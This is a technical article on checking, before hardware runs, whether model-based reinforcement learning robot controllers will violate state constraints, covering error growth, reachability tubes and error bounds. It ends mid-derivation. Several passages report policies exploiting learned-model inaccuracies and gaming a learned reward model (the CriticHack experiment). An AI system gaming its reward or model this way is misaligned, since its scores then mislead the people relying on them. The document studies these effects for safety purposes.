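# Predicting whether a model-based reinforcement learning controller will violate its constraints before it runs on hardware

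## What a check before deployment has to answer

A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps a machine's state to an action. For a wheeled robot, the state might be its position, heading and speed, and the action might be the voltage on each motor. Reinforcement learning finds this rule by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward function scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the rule to raise the expected total score. This takes many trials on a real machine. Model-based reinforcement learning therefore fits a model to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and uses the model's predictions in place of many of those trials.

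The learned model is never exactly right, so a controller that avoids every obstacle in the model may still hit one on the real machine. Before the first run, someone has to judge whether that can happen from any of the intended starting states.

### The training loop

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes training as three repeated steps: collect data from the real environment, fit the model to the data, and optimise the controller in the environment the model simulates. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) describes a generic version that starts by running a randomly initialised controller on the system to collect initial data. The algorithm then trains a neural network to predict the change in state at each step, minimising the mean squared difference between predicted and observed changes. It uses this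 network to improve the controller, runs the improved controller on the system, adds the new transitions to the data and fits the network again. It repeats these steps until the controller's performance stops improving.

The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use the model. In background planning, the model generates extra training data for a policy. In decision-time planning, it helps to choose each action as the machine runs. In the decision-time method given in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the planner draws several plausible models, computes the expected return of each candidate action sequence under them, executes only the first action of the best sequence, and then plans afresh from the next state. Once training is over, both approaches amount to a fixed rule from states to actions, so the same safety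 question applies to a neural network and to a planner.

Model-based reinforcement learning is attractive because it needs less data. Li and colleagues pretrained their model on 6 million simulator transitions, while a standard model-free method needed 250 million. The resulting controllers ran on a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, and a humanoid, Unitree G1, without further training on the hardware.

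### Why a violation has to be predicted

A state constraint is a requirement on the state, such as "keep at least this far from the wall", and the unsafe set is the set of states that break it. Designers often discourage violations with a penalty in the reward. This helps, but as Schoellig and colleagues note, standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee that the controller will satisfy any constraint. In the master's thesis *Safety Verification of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Gupta writes that model-based reinforcement learning controllers succeed in simulation but are poorly suited to hardware, especially in safety-critical systems, because they lack strong guarantees under noise.

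Ordinary movements can damage a robot. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an in-place turn swung the rear of a robot's base into a cabinet, a lift from a squat overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot, and an unusual posture drove another robot's elbow into a camera. The agent that caused these accidents wrote programs and was not a model-based reinforcement learning controller, but such a controller can cause the same kinds of accidents. Damage can also build up slowly. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for reinforcement learning research, reports that the robot wore holes in its feet while it learned.

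Teams that deploy learned controllers take manual precautions against such accidents. For *SLIM* (2025), a system that puts an arm on a four-legged robot, the developers first deployed the arm and the legs separately. They then kept the combined robot on a leash until its controller was more reliable, and they added a scripted stop that prevented damage in most cases. A stop that works only in most cases gives little assurance where people share the space with the robot. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists household assistants, autonomous vehicles and medical assistants among the uses that call for more confidence in learned policies.

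A high average reward does not show that a controller will satisfy its constraints from every starting state. On the real robot, Li and colleagues' controller earned a tracking reward of 0.90 ± 0.04, matching the 0.90 ± 0.03 of a controller trained in a high-fidelity simulator. These rewards measure how well the robot followed velocity commands on average, so they don't show how it would behave from the worst starting state.

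An average success rate can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) describes five runs that trained robot policies against a learned reward model called Robometer. Of the evaluation episodes that had earlier failed for reasons other than the robot going for the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Five comparison runs, trained on the simulator's own measure of task completion, raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. The experiment is only an analogy for constraint violations, because going for the wrong object is a mistake about the task and need not break a state constraint.

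Some safe-learning methods, known as constrained Markov decision processes, only require the expected sum of a safety cost over a run to stay within a budget. Suppose a violation costs 1 and the budget is 0.05. A controller that crashes every time from one twentieth of its starting states, and never from the others, meets the budget exactly. Schoellig and colleagues describe such formulations as trading strict guarantees for probabilistic or average ones.

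Trial runs have a related weakness. The initial set, meaning the states from which people intend to start the controller, normally contains infinitely many points, so, as Gupta and Hwang observe, nobody can sample a trajectory from each one. If one start in twenty leads to a violation, ten trials from random starts will all succeed with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. It takes 59 trials to bring that probability below 5%. Operators who start from central positions learn even less about the edges of the set. And a trial that does expose the fault does so by violating a constraint on the hardware, which is what the check is meant to prevent.

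### How small errors grow

A model could replace those trials if its predictions stayed close to the real machine's behaviour for long enough. How close they stay depends on the modelling error, which is the difference between the real next state and the predicted one, and on the horizon, which is the number of steps or length of time the check covers. It also depends on the closed loop, which is the machine and controller together, in which each action depends on the state just reached.

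A prediction several steps ahead feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input, so an error at one step shifts the starting point of the following step. Write F(x) for the real closed loop's next state from x, and G(x) for the next state that the learned model gives under the same controller. Suppose that F(x) and G(x) never differ by more than d, and that G stretches the distance between any two states by at most a factor L, its Lipschitz constant. Start the real system and the model in the same state and call the gap between them after t steps e(t). The next gap has two parts: a fresh one-step error of at most d, and the old gap, which the model has stretched to at most L·e(t). Hence

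e(t+1) ≤ d + L·e(t), with e(0) = 0.

The gap is thus at most d after one step and at most d + Ld after two. After T steps,

e(T) ≤ d(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = d(L^T − 1)/(L − 1) for L other than 1.

When L = 1, the bound is dT. When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds d/(1 − L), however long the horizon, because the closed loop shrinks existing gaps at each step. The table lists the bound as a multiple of the one-step error.

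| Stretch per step, L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 2,610 |
| 1.2 | 26.0 | about 414 million |

ANYmal D runs at 50 control steps per second, so a hundred steps is only two seconds of walking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that long predictions can generally magnify small one-step errors very quickly unless the learned dynamics pull states together. Li and colleagues try to limit this error growth by training their model on its own predictions, eight steps ahead, instead of only on single steps from recorded states.

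*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the bound for systems with randomness. The gap is then the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions, which is roughly how far one must move probability on average to turn one distribution into the other. The paper also shows that L may be the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. This matters in practice because engineers can analyse the model's constant but can only guess at the real system's.

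Their theorem fixes the sequence of actions in advance, but a controller chooses each action based on the machine's current state. L in the derivation above therefore has to describe the closed loop, and it can differ greatly from the constant of the machine alone. For example, if a machine doubles any offset at each step, L is 2 under fixed actions. If a controller then subtracts one and a half times the offset at each step, L falls to 0.5. A controller that responds too sharply can instead raise L.

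The bound is a worst case. Asadi and colleagues show that it is tight for deterministic linear models, where errors that all push in the same direction can reach it, while errors that alternate in sign partly cancel. It would be unwise to count on this cancellation, because the optimiser selects actions with a high predicted reward, including some for which the model is too optimistic. Li and colleagues saw this early in training, when predicted rewards overshot the true ones as the policy exploited small inaccuracies in the model. *The Open Ant* mentions a similar effect with a hand-built simulator, where policies learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulated dynamics instead of learning behaviour that carried over to the robot. An error that looks small on average over the data may therefore be larger in the states that the finished controller steers towards.

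### The two formal problems

Gupta and Hwang divide the safety question into two problems. Let X₀ be the initial set, U the unsafe set, π the controller and T the horizon. In discrete steps the problems read:

1. Safety verification: does every trajectory of the real closed loop that starts in X₀ stay out of U for all T steps?
2. Safe initial states: if some trajectory does not, from which states in X₀ does every trajectory stay out of U?

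A controller may still be usable when the answer to the verification problem is "no". If the violations start only from one part of X₀, operators can avoid starting the machine there and run the controller unchanged.

Both problems concern the real dynamics, which nobody knows exactly. A check has to put something computable in their place, and the usual substitute is the learned model f̂ plus an error term:

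x(t+1) = f̂(x(t), π(x(t))) + d(t), where d(t) lies in D.

The error set D contains the modelling errors that the check allows for at each step. Engineers estimate it from calibration data, which are recorded transitions or trajectories kept out of training and used only to measure error. The check assumes that d(t) can take the most harmful value in D at every step. A "yes" must hold for every starting state and every sequence of allowed errors.

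A computer can check these requirements using two sets of states. The forward reachable tube contains all states that the closed loop can visit within the horizon from the initial set, for some allowed modelling error. If it does not intersect U, the answer to the verification problem is yes. The backward reachable tube contains all states from which some allowed error can bring the closed loop into U within the horizon, and removing it from X₀ leaves the safe initial states. Exact tubes are rarely available, so most methods compute an over-approximation, which contains the true tube and may be larger.

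Either answer covers only the T steps that were checked. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a state may satisfy the constraint now and still lead to a violation that no action can prevent. For example, a car at full speed a metre from a wall has not hit it yet but cannot stop in time. To cover all future time, one needs a forward invariant set, which is a region that the closed loop never leaves once inside, and this region must lie wholly within the constraints.

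### Safe, unsafe and undecided

A check can end in three verdicts. "Safe" means the check has proved that no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set within the horizon, for any error in D. "Unsafe" means it has found a violating trajectory that the actual machine would follow. Otherwise the verdict is "undecided". This happens when the computation runs out of time, or when the computed tube touches the unsafe set but the contact may come from the over-approximation or from errors in D that never occur on the machine.

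Gupta and Hwang use only two labels, and they call a controller unsafe if the forward tube intersects the unsafe set. The unsafe label therefore covers both controllers that would crash and controllers that the computation merely failed to clear. This is cautious enough for deciding whether to deploy, but the next step depends on which case it is, because a real fault requires a new controller and a loose computation requires a better computation.

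Research on verifying neural networks distinguishes between the three outcomes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give a tool 10 points for a correct proof that a property holds, 10 points for a correct counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the answer has more than about a 94% chance of being right. Otherwise, the tool does better to leave the instance undecided. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must support it with an input, and the organisers run the network on that input to check whether the violation occurs.

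That last step is easy because the competition concerns only networks, and the organisers have the network. A closed-loop check concerns a physical machine. A trajectory that violates a constraint in the learned model might not violate it on the machine. Replaying the trajectory in the model can't show whether it would, and testing it on the machine risks an accident.

Search methods that look only for violations have the opposite limitation. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish formal verification, which seeks a proof that a system meets its specification, from falsification, which searches for an input that makes the system violate it. Falsification is effective at finding faults, but if it finds none, the system may still violate its specification.

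A check is sound if it never reports "safe" when a violation is possible under its stated assumptions. A sound check can still clear a controller that hits the wall if the real modelling error at some step falls outside D. A "safe" verdict on a controller that violates the constraint on the real system is called a false-safe result. It is the most serious mistake a check can make, and measuring how often it occurs requires experiments on hardware.

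### Checking a controller, training one safely and filtering one

The discussion so far assumes a fixed controller, but much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning has other aims, such as making training safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) heavily penalises unsafe trajectories inside the learned model, and its algorithm committed far fewer violations than model-free safe methods in several control tasks. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces falls while a simulated four-legged robot learns. The paper states that the method replaces neither emergency stops nor formal safety validation. A controller trained with either method still needs a check before it runs on hardware, because fewer violations during training do not show that it will satisfy its constraints from every starting state.

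Run-time filtering checks the controller's actions without changing the controller itself. Given the current state and a proposed action, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches for a backup trajectory from the next state into a set of states known to be safe. If it finds one, it lets the action through; otherwise it modifies the action. This check is narrower than one made before deployment, because it covers only one state and one action, and it is repeated at each step while the machine is moving. Like a check before deployment, it relies on a model and a bound on the model's error, so it is subject to the same uncertainty. A controller with a filter also behaves differently from the controller alone, so a prediction made for one does not carry over to the other.

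Verifying finished controllers is now a separate research topic. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) presents results from a friendly competition on formally verifying closed-loop systems with learned components, such as neural networks used as feedback controllers.

### A corridor example

A small invented example, which comes from no published study, shows what the question looks like with numbers in it. A robot drives down a corridor, and x(t) is its offset from the centre line after t steps. Under its controller the offset follows

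x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t) + d(t).

The learned model supplies the term 1.05 x(t), and d(t) is the modelling error. The factor 1.05 includes the controller's steering, which is slightly too weak, so any offset grows by 5% per step when d(t) is zero. The initial set is the interval from 0 to 0.6. Offsets of 1 or more are unsafe because the robot touches the wall. The horizon is 10 steps.

Suppose first that the model is exact, so that d(t) = 0. Every offset then grows by the same factor, so the trajectory that starts at 0.6 stays ahead of all the others, and it is the only one we need to check. Its offset is about 0.766 after five steps and 0.6 × 1.05^10, or about 0.977, after ten. No trajectory reaches 1 within the horizon, so a check based on the model alone returns "safe", with a margin of 0.023. An eleventh step would bring the offset to 1.026, so the same controller would fail a check over a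 horizon one step longer.

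## Measuring the model's error from held-out data

In the corridor, the model's accumulated error must stay within the margin of 0.023. If every d(t) lies between −ε and ε, the worst sequence of errors adds about 12.6ε to the offset after ten steps, the same multiple found earlier for L = 1.05. The check therefore still returns "safe" for ε = 0.0018, but not for ε = 0.002. Engineers have to estimate ε from data, and a small mistake in the estimate can change the result.

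### A constant box

Gupta and Hwang split the recorded transitions into a training set and a validation set, and fit the network to the training set alone. For each validation transition they compare the observed change in state with the predicted change, one coordinate at a time. The spread of these differences gives a bound b_i for coordinate i, and the error set is the box

D = {d : −b_i < d_i < b_i for every coordinate i}.

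The check then adds these errors to the learned model's predictions.

The errors have to be measured on held-out transitions. A network fits some of the noise in its training data, so its training errors understate its errors on new transitions. Validation errors are also too small if engineers use the validation set to choose the network's size or decide when to stop training, and calibration then requires a third set. Holding out whole runs is safer than splitting transitions at random, because consecutive transitions in a run are often nearly identical and a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the held-out set.

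In a simulation of a ground robot, Gupta and Hwang set each b_i to three standard deviations (3σ) of the held-out error. They did this for three models:

| Training transitions | σ for x | σ for y | Box for x | Box for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.00114 | 0.00120 | ±0.0034 | ±0.0036 |
| 600 | 0.00045 | 0.00053 | ±0.0014 | ±0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 0.00031 | 0.00042 | ±0.0009 | ±0.0013 |

If the corridor robot had the x errors in this table, the worst final offset would be 1.020 with the model trained on 300 transitions, which fails the check, and 0.994 with the model trained on 600, which passes. The robot and the controller are the same in both cases.

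### How often errors leave the box

A normally distributed error with mean zero stays within three standard deviations with probability 0.9973. But the check's proof holds only if every coordinate of the error stays inside the box at every step. Two coordinates over 100 steps give 200 errors. If these are independent and the box extends three standard deviations either side of zero in each coordinate, they all stay inside with probability 0.9973^200, or about 0.58.

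In the other 42% of runs, at least one error leaves the box and the proof does not apply. The chance of a collision may be far lower than 42%, since one error slightly outside the box rarely exhausts the safety margin. But the box alone shows only that the chance of avoiding a collision is at least 0.58. If the errors are normal, unbiased and independent, a modest enlargement of the box, to slightly more than four standard deviations, raises this bound to 0.99.

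The next table shows what happens to the three-standard-deviation box when those conditions fail. Each row still treats the 200 errors as independent.

| Distribution of the errors | One error inside | All 200 inside |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean zero | 0.9973 | 0.58 |
| Normal, true σ 10% above the estimate | 0.9936 | 0.28 |
| Laplace (heavier tails), mean zero | 0.9856 | 0.06 |
| Normal, mean equal to one σ | 0.9772 | 0.01 |

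An estimate of σ from 50 independent held-out errors typically has a sampling error of about 10%. Errors have heavy tails when most are small and a few are large, for example because a wheel occasionally slips. For any distribution with finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one error in nine lies three or more standard deviations from the mean.

Of the problems in the table, bias is the most harmful. The box is centred on zero, and its width depends on the standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean error. A constant error therefore shifts the errors toward one side of the box without widening it. Engineers can correct this by adding the mean held-out error to the model's predictions, but the correction fails if the bias later changes, for instance because the battery is weaker.

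Correlation between errors makes the error estimate less reliable. If a robot carries a different load in each of ten runs, 1,000 transitions from those runs contain only about ten independent observations of the load's effect. The worst-case check already allows for errors that all push the same way. Correlation can also raise the share of runs with no error outside the box, because a heavy load carried for a whole run may concentrate the large errors in a few runs.

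Correlation matters more if engineers simulate random errors instead of assuming the worst case. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) compares both approaches on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Disturbances redrawn at each step had mean zero, so they had no effect in expectation. When the disturbance always opposed the car's acceleration, simulated cars reached the goal only for disturbance levels below 0.5. The reachability computation could guarantee success only up to 0.25, so some of its conservatism came from over-approximation.

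### Bounds that vary with the state

A constant box is too wide where the model predicts well and may be too narrow where it predicts badly. Gaussian-process regression replaces it with a band whose width depends on the state. The method treats the error as an unknown function of the state and fits it to measured errors r₁, …, r_n at states x₁, …, x_n. For one coordinate, it gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ at any state x:

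μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹r

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹k(x).

The kernel k(x, x′) specifies how similar the errors at two states should be. The matrix K contains its values for all pairs of measured states, the vector k(x) contains its values between x and each measured state, and ρ² allows for noise. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), ρ = 0.1 and a single measurement, σ is 0.10 at the measured state, 0.93 one unit away and 1.00 two units away. The band μ(x) ± βσ(x) therefore widens away from measured states.

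*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses such a band as the error set for a quadrotor. In a simulated quadcopter experiment, *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) starts with a constant bound of ±0.3 m/s² and later replaces it with the three-standard-deviation interval at each state. That interval has 99.7% confidence at any single state, but a trajectory passes through many states. Confidence usually falls less over a whole run than it would with 200 independent errors, because errors at neighbouring states are similar, but the 99.7% still does not apply to the whole run.

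A uniform bound deals with this by covering the whole function at once with a chosen probability. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive one of the form

|error(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ̃(x) + η(x).

The term B·σ̃(x) accounts for the uncertainty about the function that remains given the data, and η(x) accounts for measurement noise. In one of the paper's examples, the true function goes outside the simple band μ ± σ.

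The size of η depends strongly on what engineers know about the noise. Suppose a grid of 1,000 points covers the states and the bound may fail with probability 0.01. In the formulas of Teutsch and colleagues, the multiplier on the main noise term is about 5 if engineers know the noise is sub-Gaussian (its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution), and about 447 if they know only its variance.

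The constant B is harder to obtain. It is an upper limit on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which roughly measures how irregular the function is relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that nobody can currently derive such a limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. They study algorithms that tune a controller on a real machine while trying to avoid unsafe settings. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of the SafeOpt family of these algorithms had replaced the proven factor β with a rule of thumb, usually 2, and so lost its guarantee. In their numerical experiments, the true function left the bands built with this rule of thumb even in fairly benign settings, and a wrong value of B led to significant safety violations.

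Recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) proves a uniform bound for an approximation of the regression that takes less computation, but the bound still requires B. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as samples accumulate. Treating the unknown function as a random draw from the Gaussian process avoids B, but the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends non-Bayesian bounds where robust safety guarantees are required. Fiedler and colleagues use a known Lipschitz constant and bounded noise to construct an envelope around the measured points.

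### Simulation-gap functions

With a detailed simulator, engineers can choose where to measure the model's error, because they can start the simulator in any state and apply any action. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) uses this to construct a simulation-gap function g(x, a), which bounds the difference in one coordinate between the simulator's next state S(x, a) and the model's prediction f̂(x, a). Akella, Ubellacker and Ames had earlier expressed such a gap as a single number. The model in the 2024 paper consists of hand-written equations, but the construction would work equally well for a learned model.

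The ideal g is the smallest function that satisfies |S(x, a) − f̂(x, a)| ≤ g(x, a) for every state and action. This amounts to infinitely many conditions, so they choose sample states x₁, …, x_N such that every state lies within ε of a sample, and run the simulator from each sample with every action in a finite set. They write the function as a weighted sum of chosen terms, q·p(x, a), and solve

minimise η subject to |S(x_r, a) − f̂(x_r, a)| ≤ q·p(x_r, a) ≤ η for every sample x_r and action a.

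This is a scenario program, meaning an optimisation that imposes its conditions only at sampled cases. A further term covers the states between samples. If the true difference has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the fitted function has L₂, moving a distance ε from a sample can raise the difference by at most L₁ε and lower the fitted bound by at most L₂ε. Hence

g(x, a) = q·p(x, a) + (L₁ + L₂)ε

holds at every state, provided the constants are right. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate the constants from samples, and an estimate that is too low makes the bound invalid. On a simulated pendulum, reducing ε from 0.0110 to 0.0022 cut the largest bound on the velocity error from 0.203 to 0.056. With two state coordinates, a spacing five times finer needs about 25 times as many samples.

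This version assumes that the simulator always returns the same next state for a given state and action. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested the 2024 method in the Gazebo simulator with random effects, which break this assumption. They used the method to design a controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and ran the controller 1,000 times from one starting state. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. They designed the controller with a grid-based tool, not reinforcement learning, but a learned controller checked against the same gap would face the same risk.

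Their new version repeats each simulation N times with fresh random effects and compares the model with the average next state. An average of N runs may itself be off, so they require

|average of S(x_r, a) − f̂(x_r, a)| + δ₁ ≤ q·p(x_r, a).

If the variance of the next state is at most M, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that the average of N repeats is off by more than δ₁ to M/(δ₁²N). The final function also adds the Lipschitz correction between samples, and a second allowance δ₂ because that correction uses averages too. Halving an allowance at the same confidence takes four times as many repeats.

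The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same start. Its collision rate from that start is therefore below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but the runs do not measure its rate from other starts. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of modelling randomness. The published position bound rose from about 0.063 in 2024 to 0.112 in 2026, so the new controller may have been safer only because it allowed for larger position errors.

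Sangeerth and colleagues state an overall confidence of 95.95% for the 2026 function, but the guarantee is weaker than that because their Chebyshev argument covers only one state and action at a time. One of the failure probabilities they give for each position coordinate is 0.0028. Adding it over the 441 possible actions at a single state gives more than 1, so a simple sum cannot extend the confidence to the whole function. The published numbers also conflict. An allowance of 0.01, a variance bound of 0.007 and 1,000 repeats give a failure probability of 0.07, not 0.0028, which would require an allowance of 0.05.

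The position bound of 0.112 is also eleven times the farthest the model robot can move in one 0.01-second step, which is 0.01 units. Inserting the published constants into the formula gives a bound of about 0.022, which is still twice that distance. At every step, a worst-case error of either size could exceed any correction the controller can make by steering. The paper omits the details of the controller design, so it is unclear how the design tool still found a controller.

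The data requirement is also very large. Covering the robot's three-dimensional state set with balls of radius 0.017, the stated spacing, takes at least 4.9 million balls. With 441 actions per ball and 1,000 repeats per action, data collection would take more than two trillion simulator steps. The reported collection time is 8.7 hours on one computer, so the actual sampling was probably much sparser or used some symmetry in the robot's motion.

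### From the average to a single run

The 2026 function bounds the error in the simulator's average next state, but individual runs can violate the constraints even when the average is safe. If half the runs in the corridor drift 1.2 to the right and half drift 1.2 to the left, the average offset is zero, but every run hits a wall.

The one-step bound alone isn't enough to support even a claim about the average trajectory. After one step, the runs have spread out, and in a nonlinear system their average next state usually differs from the state the system would reach from their average. For instance, if each step squares the state, runs at 0 and 1 have an average next state of 0.5, but a run starting at their average of 0.5 moves to 0.25. Sangeerth and colleagues say their guarantee covers the expected trajectory and leave robustness for the true trajectory to future work. Their 1,000 collision-free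 runs from one start are therefore evidence about single runs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

To turn the function into an error set for single runs, engineers would have to add a bound on how far each next state can fall from its average. If they can bound only the variance, the set has to be very wide. Adding up Chebyshev bounds for 200 errors guarantees that all of them fall inside with 95% probability only if the set extends 63 standard deviations either side of the mean, whereas 3.7 are enough if the errors are normal. To get a useful width, engineers therefore need to know the tails of the error distribution or use a method such as conformal prediction, which sets the width from ranked held-out errors.

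### Sensor noise, delay and actuator faults

A one-step error set contains the differences between the recorded next states and the predicted ones. These differences reflect missing physics and ordinary disturbances, but only partly reflect other faults.

Sensor noise inflates the measured prediction errors, and it can also change the controller's actions, an effect those errors don't include. Suppose a robot's next position is its current position plus the commanded movement, and the model is exact. If each position reading has independent noise with standard deviation s, the measured prediction error has standard deviation √2·s, although the modelling error is zero. The controller also acts on the noisy reading, so it may choose a different action than it would given the true state. A check that computes π(x) from the true state doesn't account for this, so it needs a separate bound on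 the sensor error, with the controller evaluated at every reading within that bound. Fisac and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the system is fully observable.

Delay makes the next state depend on an earlier action. At 50 steps per second, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels an extra 0.02 m if it receives a stop command one step late. If the recorded controller never changed speed by more than 0.1 m/s per step, the same delay produced errors of at most 0.002 m in the data. An error set built from that data would be ten times too small for a controller that brakes this hard. Adding recent actions to the model's state lets it predict the effect of the delay. A dead band, in which the motor ignores small commands, causes a similar problem for a controller that sends many small commands.

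Actuator faults are often missing from the data. If 10,000 independent transitions contain no motor failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per step at 95% confidence. At 50 steps per second, that rate would mean one failure every 67 seconds on average. Engineers therefore have to model failures separately, for example by checking the controller with one motor switched off.

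Outside disturbances can also be missing from the held-out data. When Fisac and colleagues turned on a fan that was new to their quadrotor, the disturbance fell outside the learned error set. They report that such a disturbance can cause a ground collision even under a robust safety policy. In their experiment, a monitor detected the mismatch during flight and moved the quadrotor away from the disturbance.

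### Choosing an error set

| Error set | Data | Main assumptions | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant box, ±3σ | Hundreds of held-out transitions | Errors are normal, unbiased and of similar size everywhere | Often narrow, and the same in every state |
| Gaussian-process band, fixed factor | Transitions across the relevant states | The kernel is suitable and the factor is large enough | Narrow near data, wide elsewhere |
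| Gaussian-process band, uniform bound | Transitions across the relevant states | The kernel, the noise limits and B are valid | Usually wider, and sensitive to B |
| Deterministic simulation-gap function | One simulation per sample state and action | The simulator matches the machine and has no randomness; the Lipschitz constants are valid | Fitted difference plus a term for sample spacing |
| Stochastic simulation-gap function | Many simulations per sample state and action | The simulator's average matches the machine's; the variance and Lipschitz bounds are valid | Adds allowances for averaging, but omits the spread of single runs |

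For a learned model with a modest amount of hardware data, a constant box is a reasonable start if engineers correct the bias and make the box wider than three standard deviations. They can then test the box, or a Gaussian-process band, by counting how many whole held-out runs, each as long as the horizon, have any error outside it. This count reflects bias, heavy tails and correlation within a run, without assuming a normal distribution. As with trial runs, if 59 independent runs all stay inside, engineers have 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar runs would go outside. However, the held-out runs usually come from earlier controllers, and the finished controller may produce states and actions that those controllers seldom did.

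## Checking that the controller stays where the error was measured

Suppose every held-out transition of the corridor robot starts at an offset of 0.8 or less. In the model, a robot that starts at 0.6 passes 0.8 on the sixth step, so the last four of its ten transitions start where nobody has measured the error. A check that uses the same error set for those transitions assumes the model is as accurate there as it was on the held-out data, but training gives engineers a reason to doubt this.

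### Why training leads away from the data

Suppose a training algorithm compares 100 controllers that would all earn the same reward on the real machine. The model's prediction for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The predictions are right on average, but the highest is about 2.5 too high. If the algorithm chooses the controller with the highest prediction, it chooses the one whose reward the model overestimates most.

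The usual name for this is model exploitation (*RENEW*, 2026). According to *World Models* (2018), a policy that exploits its model usually fails in the real environment because it visits states far from the training data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the actions change too, and that model errors tend to become more likely as the policy moves further from the one that collected the data. For example, if a model overestimates tyre grip at high speed, training will favour fast turns, which may be rare in the data.

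*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a sufficiently good model avoids the problem. It defines a model as exploitable if some policy has a higher predicted reward than another but a lower real reward. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable once the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies have the same reward. The proof compares the gradients of predicted and real reward, which describe how each responds to small changes in the policy. If the gradients point in different directions anywhere, some small change raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one.

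The theorem does not show that training will find such a change, or that the loss will be large. The paper therefore also derives a horizon within which large misrankings are impossible. With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance ε and a largest difference δ between the real and predicted transition probabilities, it is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. For a deterministic machine and model, δ is 1 if any prediction is wrong, however slightly, and H falls to 2. The formula concerns reward, so it does not directly predict constraint violations.

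Some experiments found little exploitation of model errors. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a policy earned similar rewards in the model and in the real environment. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between the two on a two-link pendulum swing-up task, and suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step helped. But similar rewards do not show that the constraints hold, and comparing them requires running the controller in the real environment, which is not yet possible at the time of the check.

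### What finite data cannot rule out

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, prove a limit on what any check can conclude about places without data. In their setting, a deterministic check receives a model, a finite set of one-step transitions with bounded measurement noise, and a fixed sequence of actions. It either returns a tube or abstains. Ideally, the tube would have three properties:

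- It contains the trajectory of every system that fits the data.
- Its width is finite in the coordinates that matter for safety.
- It does not rely on any assumption about the error away from the data.

If the action sequence reaches a state and action with no observation nearby, no tube can have all three.

The corridor shows why. Suppose the model predicted every recorded transition exactly. Starting at an offset of 0.6, the robot reaches 0.844 after seven steps. Imagine two robots that match the model everywhere except at offsets between 0.835 and 0.853, where there are no data. At 0.844, the first robot's next offset exceeds the prediction by *a*, and the second robot's falls below it by *a*. Both robots would have produced the recorded data, so the check receives the same input and must return the same tube for both.

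After the eighth step the robots are at 0.886 + a and 0.886 − a, so a tube that contains both must be at least 2a wide. The data place no limit on a, so no finite width is enough for every a. Even with a = 0.03, the first robot ends at 1.010 and touches the wall, while the second ends at 0.944.

A finite tube becomes possible if engineers limit the size of the error and how sharply it can change. Huang and colleagues show that the tube still has a minimum width, because two systems within these limits can fit the same data and then separate. If step τ moves one system by a small amount +a in coordinate k from the path they had shared, and the other by −a, they are 2a apart, and the tube's half-width at the horizon is at least

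a‖P G e_k‖ − C a².

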